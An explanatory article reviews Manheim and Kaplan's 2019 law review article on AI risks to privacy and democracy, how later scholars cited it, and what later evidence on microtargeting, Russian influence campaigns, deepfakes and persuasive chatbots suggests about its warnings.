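# The Reception and Influence of Manheim and Kaplan's "Artificial Intelligence: Risks to Privacy and Democracy" (2019)

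## What did Manheim and Kaplan argue in 2019?

*Artificial Intelligence: Risks to Privacy and Democracy* is an 83-page law review article that Karl Manheim and Lyric Kaplan published in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology in 2019. They argued that artificial intelligence (AI) erodes privacy, which they considered common knowledge by then, and that it poses an "even greater threat" to democracy, which they thought few people had noticed. They wanted Congress to pass laws written specifically for AI but doubted that it would do so soon.

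Manheim is a constitutional lawyer who joined the full-time faculty of Loyola Law School in Los Angeles in 1984, according to the school's faculty profile, *Manheim, Karl M*. His earlier articles dealt with rent control, ballot initiatives and internet domain names, and much of the 2019 article is also constitutional argument. Kaplan was then an associate in the privacy group of a Los Angeles law office. Kaplan later worked for companies that build AI, first Snap and then Adobe, according to Stanford Law School's conference biography, *Lyric Kaplan*.

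The article grew out of a lecture at Kansai University in Osaka in April 2018, a month after newspapers exposed the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. On SSRN, a repository where academics post drafts, Manheim and Kaplan dated the text 25 October 2018 and last revised it on 29 April 2019. While they were making the final edits, the Mueller Report, the special counsel's account of Russian interference in the 2016 US election, was released, and they added it to the footnotes. In early 2025 Kaplan adapted the article for Deseret Magazine, keeping the argument and the main example and adding the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and recent American state laws.

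### From personal data to steered choices

Manheim and Kaplan worried mostly about one kind of AI, machine learning, in which programs work out their own rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These programs improve with more data, so a company gains more from having the best data than from having the best algorithm. This gives companies a reason to collect more data than they need and to use it in ways they never disclosed.

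The data comes from phones, browsers, street cameras and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors that send data over a network). A single data set may reveal little about a person, but data fusion merges separate sets into one detailed profile. Removing names is weak protection because AI is good at matching records that look unrelated. Manheim and Kaplan cite a University of Melbourne study that re-identified patients in supposedly anonymous Australian billing records, and a researcher who identified celebrities in New York taxi data and found where they went and what they tipped.

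Profiles of this kind threaten privacy in two senses. The first is informational privacy, which is control over who collects, sees and uses information about oneself. Surveillance by companies or the government takes that control away. Under the third-party doctrine in American law, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches generally does not cover data that the government gets from someone else who already holds it. The police can therefore get data from a bank, a map application or a phone company unless a statute forbids it.

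Decisional privacy, which the article also calls autonomy, is the freedom to make one's own choices without intrusion. Manheim and Kaplan worry that online behavioral advertising threatens it. In this kind of advertising, companies that operate between websites and advertisers use personal data to fit each advertisement to its viewer. Manheim and Kaplan grant that this saves shoppers time and pays for free services, but they object that a sufficiently detailed profile lets an advertiser create wants that the buyer mistakes for a reasoned choice. They describe a scale from persuasion through manipulation to coercion and note that philosophers dispute the boundaries. They do not draw the boundaries themselves or cite any measurement of how much such advertising changes what people buy. These omissions matter because all their later claims about voters rely on the same mechanism.

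The article cites an IBM survey in which 78 percent of American consumers called a company's ability to safeguard their data extremely important, but only 20 percent completely trusted companies to do it. Manheim and Kaplan interpret the gap as a sign of powerlessness, since companies do not negotiate their terms and anyone who declines the data collection loses the service. In the 2025 adaptation, Kaplan extended this concern to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request and could make a new advertisement for each person, built around that person's hopes and fears.

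### From shoppers to voters

Manheim and Kaplan argue that political actors use advertisers' methods, including microtargeting, which means sending different messages to small groups or individuals chosen from data about them. Manheim and Kaplan accept campaign uses of data that are mostly open and traceable and that rely on lawfully obtained data. They condemn covert uses that rely on improperly obtained data and can't be traced to a sender. They then set out four threats to elections.

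Manheim and Kaplan discuss cyberattacks first. They say Russian operatives tried to get into election software and equipment in at least 21 states, attacked a voting software company, and broke into the email of a hundred local election officials, but relied mainly on leaking what they stole from the Democratic National Committee and Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. The evidence for the intrusions is solid but has little to do with AI. Manheim and Kaplan rely on a CBS News report, a trade magazine and a consulting firm's predictions for the claim that machine learning helps attackers pick targets and stay ahead of defenders. They also acknowledge that AI helps defenders.

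The next threat is psychographic profiling, which means inferring personality traits from personal data in order to choose messages that will sway a person. Cambridge Analytica is the article's worked example, and the account runs as follows:

- The researcher Aleksandr Kogan and graduate students at Cambridge University harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users without their consent.
- A personality quiz scored participants on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.
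- AI combined the scores with other data, up to 5,000 items per person, to infer emotions, political preferences and likely behavior. The firm ended up with profiles of 230 million Americans.
- The firm used the profiles to promote Donald Trump, and the campaigns of Ben Carson and Ted Cruz used them as well. In the run-up to the election, audiences received up to 50,000 variants of advertisements a day.

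Manheim and Kaplan's account of Cambridge Analytica covers every stage of their argument, from collecting data without consent to combining it, building profiles, and trying to steer voters' choices. They quote the boast of the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, that he had put Trump in the White House, but they don't estimate how many votes the profiles changed, a question left to later research. There was already reason to be cautious about the firm's claims, since one of their footnotes cites an article in The Atlantic whose headline said that not even Cambridge Analytica believed its hype.

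A 2010 Facebook experiment, which Manheim and Kaplan take from the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, is better evidence of an effect on voters. Facebook showed some users which of their friends had voted that day, and turnout rose enough that the method could hypothetically affect an election result. But the experiment showed an effect on whether people voted, not on whom they voted for, and it used news about friends rather than personality profiles. It therefore supports a warning about the power of platforms better than one about psychographics.

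Manheim and Kaplan also object to the secrecy of covert social media campaigns, whether or not the messages work. Election law relies on disclosure of who pays and who speaks, and these campaigns avoid disclosing either. As a result, regulators cannot see illegal or foreign spending, and false statements never get the public scrutiny that might curb them.

The third threat is fake news, which covers topical content that is fabricated, distorted, misleading or out of context. In the last three months of the 2016 campaign, the leading false election stories drew about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook, more than the leading stories from major news websites. When the Federal Communications Commission considered repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017, fakes, bots and organized campaigns accounted for 21 million of the 22 million comments it received. People wrote the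 hoax stories of 2016, and AI was used to target them. Manheim and Kaplan also accuse AI recommendation algorithms, such as YouTube's, of promoting conspiracy theories.

Manheim and Kaplan expected AI to produce more of the fake content. A deepfake is audio, image or video made or altered by AI to show something that did not happen. The technique they describe trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce fakes and the other to detect them. They also mention, in a few lines, that programs could already write convincing text, and that OpenAI had declined to release the code of one of them for fear of misuse. With hindsight, this passage is among the more important in the article.

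The last threat Manheim and Kaplan describe is the loss of trusted institutions, above all the press. Once fake news is common, they argue, politicians can dismiss accurate but unwelcome reporting as fake. Legal writers call the benefit of this tactic the "liar's dividend," a term the article doesn't use. Manheim and Kaplan also argue that social media is replacing newspapers and that its algorithms determine what people see. They write that most Americans get their news from social media. Kaplan was more careful in 2025, citing a Pew Research Center finding that over half of American adults get at least some of their news there.

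Manheim and Kaplan concede that some of the influence campaigns were "just good old psychological warfare", but they argue that AI makes old methods cheaper, better aimed and harder to trace.

### Opacity and bias

Manheim and Kaplan argue that AI can undermine equality and due process even when no one intends harm. The problem is opacity, the inability of affected people, courts or the public to learn how an AI system reached its output. Opacity is partly technical, since a neural network adjusts millions of connections and even its developers may be unable to reconstruct how it reached a result. It is also commercial, because courts and agencies license software from vendors, who protect it as a trade secret.

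The article's example is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. COMPAS, a risk-assessment program sold by Northpointe, rated Eric Loomis at high risk of reoffending based on his answers to a series of questions. Loomis challenged his sentence because he could not examine the algorithm. The court rejected the challenge, reasoning that knowing the score gave him enough transparency and that the judge could ignore it. Northpointe's ownership of the algorithm, more than the complexity of the mathematics, kept Loomis from examining it, so a legislature could remove the obstacle.

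A program trained on racially biased sentencing records will reproduce the bias while appearing neutral. The news organization ProPublica studied risk scores in Florida and found that the scoring program wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

Manheim and Kaplan argue that American constitutional law is badly placed to respond. The Supreme Court has held that a discriminatory result violates the Equal Protection Clause only if someone intended it. Intent usually requires a human being, so a decision that an algorithm makes or shapes may be beyond the Constitution's reach, however biased it is. The state action doctrine also exempts private companies from most constitutional duties, and they own most of the AI. This is the article's most tightly reasoned argument, and unlike the election chapter, it does not depend on how easily people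 can be persuaded.

### What they asked of Congress

Manheim and Kaplan rejected the view of some lawyers that existing rules on privacy, discrimination and safety could stretch to cover AI. They recalled a 1990s dispute in which Judge Frank Easterbrook mocked the idea of a special law of cyberspace as a "law of the horse", and they sided with his opponent, Lawrence Lessig, who held that software code regulates behavior much as statutes do. On this view, if legislators leave AI alone, its developers will in effect write the rules.

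Manheim and Kaplan's first list, at pages 181 and 182, covers privacy, and they call it a wish list. They want Congress to treat information privacy as a fundamental right, require companies to build privacy into their products, and let companies use personal data only when people opt in. People would own their data, learn about its later uses, and be able to sue over violations. Much of this follows Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act. Manheim and Kaplan go further and ask for outside audits of data fusion, and for human supervision and a stated justification when automated decisions use personal information. They also recommend blockchain, a shared digital ledger, to let people control and sell their own data.

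A second list of proposals, at pages 183 and 184, concerns AI itself. Developers would open their training data to inspection and make their systems' results reproducible by outsiders with no stake in them. Machines would not make decisions affecting fundamental rights, and would have to disclose that they are machines. Large platforms that failed to take feasible steps against disinformation would lose some of their immunity from lawsuits, and regulators could break up AI companies that held too much power. To close the constitutional gap, Congress would override the intent requirement and the state action doctrine. Manheim and Kaplan suggest doing this through parallel statutory rights that bind private companies, modeled on the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

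The lists include direct remedies for opacity and bias but address elections less directly, although the danger there is supposedly greater. For elections, they include the limit on platform immunity and the disclosure rule for machines. Neither list has an item on voting equipment or political advertising.

### Claims that later events can test

Manheim and Kaplan acknowledge that some scientists and philosophers warn that AI could endanger humanity's existence, but write that they "do not go nearly that far" (page 187). They consider climate change a more serious problem than AI (page 113). They write that the growing use of AI is "at least partly to blame" for the decline in democracy scores around the world, but do not estimate its share (page 186).

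Their own predictions mostly lack numbers and dates:

1. Fake news "will get much worse" as the tools for making it become commonplace (page 148).
2. Fact-checking and detection will not keep up, and "the advantage goes to fake news" (page 150).
3. Russian influence campaigns against elections are likely to continue (pages 137 and 138).
4. Privacy will continue to erode as long as powerful interests try to control people's choices (page 133).
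5. Congress is unlikely to adopt the recommendations in the near term (page 185).
6. Without a national dialogue and legislation of some form, privacy and democracy could be mostly a memory in a decade, which means by 2029 (page 185).

The more exact or absolute forecasts are ones they relayed from others:

7. By 2022 most people in mature economies would consume more false information than true, a forecast that Gartner (2017), a research firm, had addressed to technology managers (page 146).
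8. The networking company Cisco expected 50 billion new connected devices by 2020 and a trillion by 2022 (page 123).
9. In the contest between AI that makes fakes and AI that detects them, the detector "always loses", a line from a New York Times report (page 148).

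## Where does the article stand in legal scholarship, and what is it cited for?

Manheim and Kaplan's article is a survey that covers more threats than most early legal writing on AI and treats each briefly. Five later works that cite it do so mostly for the general claim that AI endangers democracy, or for a single point about elections or courts. Only one of the five, an undergraduate thesis, criticizes it directly.

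### Early legal writing on AI

Manheim and Kaplan described their article as joining "an emerging discourse" on how AI destabilizes society (page 113). The subject was still new to Congress, which held its first hearing on AI in late 2016. But the threat to democracy was better known than Manheim and Kaplan suggested, as their footnotes show. They cite a 2017 Scientific American article titled "Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?", a July 2018 Foreign Affairs article about "digital authoritarianism," and a November 2018 Brookings Institution report on the use of technology to suppress votes.

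Legal scholars had also been writing about how to govern AI for several years. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer asked whether legislatures, agencies or courts were best equipped to manage AI's risks. He proposed a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe, with limited liability for harm for the makers of certified systems and strict liability for the makers of uncertified ones. Manheim and Kaplan, who unlike Scherer also write about elections, quote his remark that AI had so far developed "in a regulatory vacuum." They propose many more rules than he did, but neither of their lists names an agency to enforce them.

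Ryan Calo's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) is closer to their article in form, because it is also a survey. Calo sorted the open policy questions under headings such as justice and equity, the use of force, safety, privacy and power, and the displacement of workers. He aimed more to map the field for policymakers than to warn them. His survey has no heading for elections, but it covers weapons and jobs, on which Manheim and Kaplan have no chapters.

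*Constitutional Democracy and Technology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the European Commission official Paul Nemitz, has the thesis closest to Manheim and Kaplan's. Overton (2025), in *Overcoming Racial Harms to Democracy from Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes the subject of Nemitz's article as the concentration of digital power and the danger this poses to democracy and functioning markets. Nemitz argued that companies' ethics codes cannot replace binding law made by elected legislatures, and that developers should build democracy, human rights and the rule of law into AI from the design stage. Manheim and Kaplan also distrust self-regulation. They add an analysis of American constitutional doctrine, in particular why the intent requirement and the state action doctrine leave courts unable to fill the gap.

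Chesney and Citron (2019) devoted all of *Deep Fakes* to one technology, while Manheim and Kaplan's survey covers deepfakes within a six-page section on fake news. Chesney and Citron called their article the "first in-depth assessment" of the causes and consequences of deepfakes. In it, they coined the term "liar's dividend" and examined a wide range of possible responses, including criminal penalties, civil liability, economic sanctions, covert action, and digital trails that would prove a recording authentic.

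Later authors can build on a specialized article of that kind. Painter (2023), in *Deepfake 2024*, refers readers in the first footnote to 37 pages of Chesney and Citron for the legal problems and possible remedies, then makes a narrower proposal. The Federal Election Commission would sponsor an alert system in which computer scientists quickly examined suspected deepfakes of candidates. Public warnings would label the fakes but not address whether the political message was misleading, because judging the message would invite First Amendment challenges.

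The table of contents shows that Manheim and Kaplan spread their 83 pages thinly. Threats to privacy take up about 17 pages, threats to elections and institutions about 19, and opacity and bias about 8. The longest section on a single threat, psychographic profiling, is about seven pages. The chapter on regulation is about 25 pages, but most of it describes existing law and other people's proposals, and Manheim and Kaplan's own recommendations fill only about four.

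The article can fairly be called a broad survey, and its combination of privacy and democracy was not entirely new. Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi had published *How Digital Assistants Can Harm Our Autonomy, Privacy, and Democracy* in 2017, although they started from a narrower concern, the economic power of digital platforms. Manheim and Kaplan covered more ground, following personal data from the phone to the advertiser, the political campaign and the courtroom. Their constitutional argument comes closest to a doctrine of their own, but it takes up only part of the eight pages on opacity and bias.

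### Downloads and citation counts

By 16 May 2025, the SSRN page for Manheim and Kaplan's article had recorded 4,960 downloads and 14,956 views of the abstract. SSRN ranked the article 4,075th among its papers. These figures leave out people who used the free copy on the Yale journal's website, and a download doesn't show that anyone read the text. Outside the law reviews, The Living Library, an online digest of research on governance, reposted the abstract.

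Citation counts come closer to measuring influence, but each of the common ones has gaps. HeinOnline counts citations only within its own library, mostly law journals, so it misses much of what political scientists and computer scientists write. Google Scholar covers more fields and also includes working papers and student theses. Semantic Scholar extracts references with software, which tends to handle reference lists better than the long footnotes of law reviews. In all of these totals, a citation counts the same whether the citing author relied on an argument or only added the title to a list.

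### What later authors use it for

The earliest of the five citing works is Radavoi's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Freedom, Rationality, Rule of Law* (2020), an essay calling for a public debate about AI, published in a Texas civil liberties journal. Von Struensee's working paper, *The Role of Social Movements, Coalitions, and Workers*, and Sigalas's undergraduate thesis at the University of the Aegean, *Artificial Intelligence: Dangers to Privacy and Democracy*, followed in 2021. Gingerich's *Is Spotify Bad for Democracy?* appeared in 2022 in the same Yale journal that had published Manheim and Kaplan. Overton's article appeared in the Iowa Law Review in 2025.

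Five works are too few to show how common each kind of use is, but the pages they name are informative:

| Citing work | Page cited | Point the citation accompanies | Subject of the cited page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radavoi | 109, 133–134 | "Weaponized AI" manipulates voters | Introduction; start of the election chapter |
| Radavoi | 151 | Social media drowns out the press | Loss of trusted institutions |
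| von Struensee | 188 | Governments use AI for risk assessments | Surveillance in China |
| Sigalas | 150 | Manheim and Kaplan are uncritical of the press | Loss of trusted institutions |
| Gingerich | 133 | AI poses risks to democracy | Start of the election chapter |
| Gingerich | 148 | False information deceives voters | Fake news |
| Gingerich | 157 | Risk scores in sentencing threaten due process | Opacity |
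| Overton | 111 | Scholars have studied AI and democracy broadly | Statement of the article's purpose |

Overton's use of the article is the most general. Overton cites it in a footnote with nine other works on AI and democracy and quotes only Manheim and Kaplan's description of what it covers (p. 111), so the citation relies on the article's topic and none of its evidence. The next footnote, on deepfakes in elections, begins with Chesney and Citron.

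Overton then connects two subjects that Manheim and Kaplan had treated separately, elections and racial bias. They discussed bias mainly as a problem in sentencing and similar decisions about individuals. Overton considers bias in running elections, such as when AI maintains voter rolls or checks signatures on mailed ballots. Politicians could also use AI to find messages that lower turnout among voters of color, and hackers could swamp the election offices that serve those voters with frivolous records requests. Manheim and Kaplan's argument about the intent requirement is relevant here because a biased signature checker may discriminate without anyone intending it, but Overton does not use that argument in the footnote.

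Radavoi draws more on the article, but only on its introduction and chapter on democracy. Radavoi writes that covert, targeted propaganda makes voters easier to manipulate and that the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election are "a testament to that." The footnote cites Manheim and Kaplan, although they never estimated whether such propaganda changed any votes. Radavoi also borrows their phrase "cacophony of noise" to describe the social media in which the free press loses its voice.

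Radavoi covers much of the same ground as Manheim and Kaplan, including surveillance, opaque algorithms and the *Loomis* case, but does not cite them on surveillance or *Loomis*. For surveillance, Radavoi draws on *The Digital Person*, a 2004 book by the privacy scholar Daniel Solove. For *Loomis*, Radavoi uses the court's opinion and several articles on sentencing algorithms, which examine the case in more depth than Manheim and Kaplan did. One of them points out that a vendor has a commercial reason to make its program err toward prison, because the public will notice a violent crime by someone the program recommended releasing but will rarely notice a prisoner who would have been harmless if released.

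Gingerich does cite Manheim and Kaplan on sentencing. His introduction divides legal scholarship on AI into work on risks to the people an algorithm assesses, such as defendants, borrowers and tenants, and work on risks to the people who receive its recommendations, such as voters. He cites Manheim and Kaplan in both groups, as he does few other works, which illustrates their range. They are his only source for the point that AI can deceive voters with false information. He cites Chesney and Citron instead for forged photographs and videos later in the same sentence, although the page he had just cited from Manheim and Kaplan also discusses deepfakes.

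Gingerich then faults this whole literature for concentrating on elections and other formal institutions. He says it neglects "cultural democracy," by which he means democratic control over the ways of life, tastes and ideas of a good life that circulate in a society. Spotify's algorithm, for example, recommends music based on what listeners already like. He argues that this may entrench their tastes and make them less likely to come across something they didn't expect to enjoy. A shared culture needs such surprises to change. He admits that these platforms probably help cultural democracy in some ways, and that his argument depends on assumptions about how companies make money and how people use the services.

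The criticism applies to Manheim and Kaplan's election chapter, where recommendation algorithms matter because they spread conspiracy theories. Gingerich thinks a recommendation can do harm even when every song or film is innocuous. The criticism applies less well to their account of decisional privacy, which is about companies shaping what people want. In their introduction, they mention the covert modification of the behavior of "consumers, viewers, and voters" (page 109). That account is the part of their article closest to Gingerich's subject, but the pages he cites in his introduction are about elections and sentencing.

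Von Struensee writes that governments use automated systems for risk assessments, and the footnote lists *Loomis*, an article about *Loomis*, and Manheim and Kaplan at "106, 188." Page 188 is about Chinese surveillance, not risk assessments in American courts. Since 106 and 188 are the first and last pages of the article, von Struensee probably meant to give the page range. If so, the footnote refers to the article as a whole, although it has the form of a pinpoint citation.

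### The one direct criticism

Sigalas objects that Manheim and Kaplan focus mostly on American democracy after the 2016 election and often miss the longer history. For example, they state on page 150 that the press developed "norms of objectivity and balance" during the twentieth century, but Sigalas says they don't ask how the press gained its standing or whether it deserved the public's trust.

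This point affects one of the four threats to elections that Manheim and Kaplan identify, the loss of trusted institutions. If newspapers earned some of the distrust, then fake news and social media algorithms are responsible for less of the decline than Manheim and Kaplan imply. They offer no way to separate the two causes. The complaint about their focus on America is weaker, since they spend nearly ten pages on European privacy law, discuss the European Parliament's proposals on robotics, and end with China. They do take the value of democracy for granted, as they say in their conclusion (page 187).

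Sigalas also shows why a definition of democracy would have helped. The thesis takes up an analysis by Engin Bozdag and Jeroen van den Hoven of filter bubbles, the narrow range of content that people see when algorithms personalize their feeds. Whether a filter bubble harms democracy, and how, depends on what democracy is for:

- If it is for individual freedom, the harm is that people have fewer choices and may not know it.
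- If it is for reaching agreement through public discussion, the harm is that people rarely meet opposing views.
- If it is for challenging those in power, the harm is that someone else controls the information a challenger needs.
- If it is for airing lasting disagreements, the harm is that minority views stay out of sight.

The remedies differ as well. Sigalas notes that removing bias from the selection of content might satisfy the first two conceptions but would not ensure that minority views were heard. Manheim and Kaplan move between several of these ideas, including autonomy, informed debate, and trust in institutions, but never say which matters most, so it is hard to tell which of their many recommendations should come first.

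None of the pages in the table, including the mistakenly cited page 188, is in Manheim and Kaplan's chapters on privacy or regulation. The citing authors used the article to describe a danger to democracy and used other sources for privacy law and remedies. This may be partly because several of the citations come from introductions, where authors describe a problem before proposing anything. It also fits the article itself, which has a few quotable pages on each threat and lists reforms without developing them in detail.

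### Kaplan's later essay

In 2019 Manheim and Kaplan declined to call AI a threat to humanity's existence. But when the editors of Deseret Magazine introduced Kaplan's 2025 adaptation of the article, they summarized him as arguing that unregulated AI is an "existential risk" that could lead to a "totalitarian cyberdystopia." They paired the essay with one by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who contends that AI could produce the most efficient and transparent government in history.

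The change is smaller than the new label suggests. Writers on existential risk usually use the term for human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, while the editors' summary describes the end of free government. Manheim and Kaplan had already warned of that on their last page, writing that the United States could end up "going the way of China" unless it dealt with the risks to privacy and democracy.

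## Were its warnings about elections borne out?

Campaigns, consultants and foreign governments have used most of the techniques that Manheim and Kaplan warned about. But researchers who looked for effects on votes have found little evidence of any, and the effect on public trust is still disputed. The best evidence that AI can change political opinions comes from experiments in which people talk with a chatbot, and personal profiles matter much less in those experiments than Manheim and Kaplan expected.

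### Cambridge Analytica and personality profiles

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spent three years investigating the political use of personal data. Its staff examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and tried to reverse-engineer what Cambridge Analytica had done. It gave its final account in a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020).

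The letter supports Manheim and Kaplan on data collection and data fusion. About 300,000 people used Aleksandr Kogan's quiz app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends. In total, it took data from an estimated maximum of 87 million people worldwide. (Manheim and Kaplan wrote that all 87 million were American.) The firm received data on about 30 million American voters and matched it to voter files and commercial records by name, birth date and location. It then scored voters on partisanship and personality.

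The letter gives much less support to the idea that the firm's methods were new and powerful. Most of them came from free, widely used software libraries. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO thought their accuracy for anyone else was "likely much lower," and the firm's own staff had doubts. The ICO also thought the firm might have exaggerated the size of its database, and Manheim and Kaplan had repeated the firm's figures. In September 2015, the firm's data sets included psychographic data on only 30 million people, with ten data points each.

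It is less clear whether the profiles reached voters. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of the data, including in the 2016 presidential race, but it could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign used Kogan's data. It found that Cambridge Analytica took no part in the Brexit campaign beyond some early work on the UK Independence Party's data. Brexit was therefore a weak example of covert propaganda for Radavoi to use, at least with regard to the firm. The ICO was enforcing data protection law and did not try to estimate how many votes changed.

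Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested the underlying idea with one personality trait, openness to experience. They ran four online studies in Britain, one with 440 people and three with about 800 each. Participants rated ten political ads for persuasiveness on a five-point scale and answered a personality questionnaire. A language model had already scored how well the wording of each ad would suit open people. The researchers standardized both scores and defined the mismatch as the absolute difference between them:

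|z(person's openness) − z(ad's openness)|

Ratings of real Facebook ads fell as the mismatch grew, with coefficients of −0.07 and −0.08 in the first two studies. The other two studies used ads that AI had rewritten for people high or low in openness. Their effects were smaller, at −0.03 for ChatGPT and a statistically insignificant −0.01 for the older GPT-3.

Simchon and colleagues calculated that, compared with a typical mismatch, a perfect match would lead another 2,490 people in every 100,000 to rate an ad's persuasiveness above the midpoint of the scale. They point out that elections are often decided by smaller margins. But people who rate an ad as persuasive may not have changed their minds, let alone their votes. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, object that people give higher ratings to messages they already agree with, and that studies using such ratings find much larger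 effects than studies that measure opinions afterward.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, did measure opinions afterward. Their website fed facts about each participant's demographics and politics to GPT-4, which wrote a message for that person on one of four policy issues. Compared with a control group, the results were:

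- Messages tailored to the reader moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points.
- Messages tailored to the wrong traits moved it by 3.12 points.
- A single generic message, the best GPT-4 could write, moved it by 6.20 points.

The gap between the tailored and generic messages was not statistically significant, and tailoring a message to nine facts about a person worked no better than tailoring it to one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

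This does not settle whether psychographic targeting works, since Hackenburg and Margetts tailored messages to people's demographics and politics but not their personality. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with two critics that better models or different methods might still find an advantage. They also cite a large earlier evaluation by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which targeting helped on some issues. If targeting works, telling people about it may not protect them, judging by the finding in the title of *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. That would be a problem for Manheim and Kaplan, who expected disclosure to restrain campaigns.

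A more basic reason for doubt is that advertising has only small effects on shoppers and voters. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis in which a one percent increase in advertising raised sales by only about a tenth of a percent. They also cite a review of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout.

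Campaigns have also used microtargeting less than Manheim and Kaplan feared. According to research that Simon and Altay review, campaigns around the world spend most of their targeting money on ads aimed at people based on a single trait, such as gender.

### Russian accounts and cyberattacks

Manheim and Kaplan described the Russian Internet Research Agency's 3,841 Twitter accounts as part of a "highly adaptive AI operation" (page 137). In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues examined what those accounts achieved. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and linked their answers to the posts in each person's feed.

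Eady and colleagues estimate that posts from Russian accounts could have reached 32 million Americans in the eight months before the election. But one percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, were exposed to about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

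Eady and colleagues then compared each person's preference in April 2016 with their eventual vote. They estimated that exposure changed the vote for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The top of that interval is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so a shift of that size among Twitter users would be far smaller across the whole electorate, and Clinton would have needed to win other states too. The study is observational, covers one platform, and leaves out the theft and release of Democratic emails, which Manheim and Kaplan considered the main Russian method.

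Manheim and Kaplan correctly predicted that Russian campaigns would continue, though this was a safe prediction. Social media companies warned of new Russian efforts before the 2020 election. In September 2024, American intelligence agencies reported that generative AI was speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionized them.

Before the 2024 vote, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency judged that generative AI would probably amplify existing cyberattack risks to election systems without creating new ones. Simon and Altay quote both assessments. The assessments are closer to Manheim and Kaplan's more modest claim, that AI makes old methods cheaper and better, than to their statement that AI is "an indispensable tool" for undermining democratic participation (page 136).

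### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

Manheim and Kaplan were right that AI text generators would become commonplace. The one they mentioned in 2019 was OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model later that year, and much stronger successors followed. By 2024, Hackenburg and Margetts wrote that people could no longer reliably tell AI text from human text.

Two early cases seemed to confirm the rest of the warning. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio clip spread in which the leading pro-European candidate appeared to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost to that of Robert Fico, who was friendlier to Russia. In January 2024, automated calls imitating Joe Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's presidential primary. Biden still won, as a write-in candidate. Bernard (2024), in *Study Suggests We Should Worry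 About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI*, singled out both cases when few of the harms expected from generative AI had appeared.

The Slovak clip is the best candidate for a deepfake that changed a national election result, but the evidence that it did so is thin. It went viral and the side it favored won, but nobody has measured how many votes it changed. Simon and Altay cite an analysis by Nadal and Jančárik, who argue that distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia explain both why the clip spread and why Fico won.

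Simon and Altay argue that the predicted wave of AI deception never came in 2024, when countries with nearly half the world's population held elections. They collected counts from several places:

| Where | What the count covered | Share involving AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items examined by fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| United States | Election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
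| Worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | Under 1% |
| Worldwide | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |

In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the general election. Most deception used older and cheaper methods, such as real photographs with false captions.

Simon and Altay explain this through demand. People who want false stories that flatter their side could already find plenty, and a more realistic fake adds little for them. Everyone else gets most of their news from a few sources they trust, and a stranger's video rarely reaches them. Manheim and Kaplan wrote almost entirely about supply, meaning how easy it would become to make and spread fakes.

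The counts may be too low, because fact-checkers can only count the AI content they recognize, and synthetic text is harder to recognize than a cloned voice. Simon and Altay accept that better data is needed, and say the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones. AI has also become cheaper and far more capable since 2024, so the lack of strong effects that year is weak evidence about the US midterms of November 2026.

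### Chatbots that persuade

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published large experiments on a method that Manheim and Kaplan had not foreseen, in which an AI model talks with a voter, argues for a candidate or policy, and answers the voter's objections.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report experiments they ran during the 2024 American presidential race and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, which had about 2,300 participants, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland shifted by around ten points. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Lin and colleagues describe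 the effects as larger than those usually found for video advertisements.

The *Science* study, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, was much larger, covering nearly 77,000 people, more than 91,000 conversations, 707 political issues and 19 AI models, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model made it about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade helped more, while personalizing its arguments helped relatively little.

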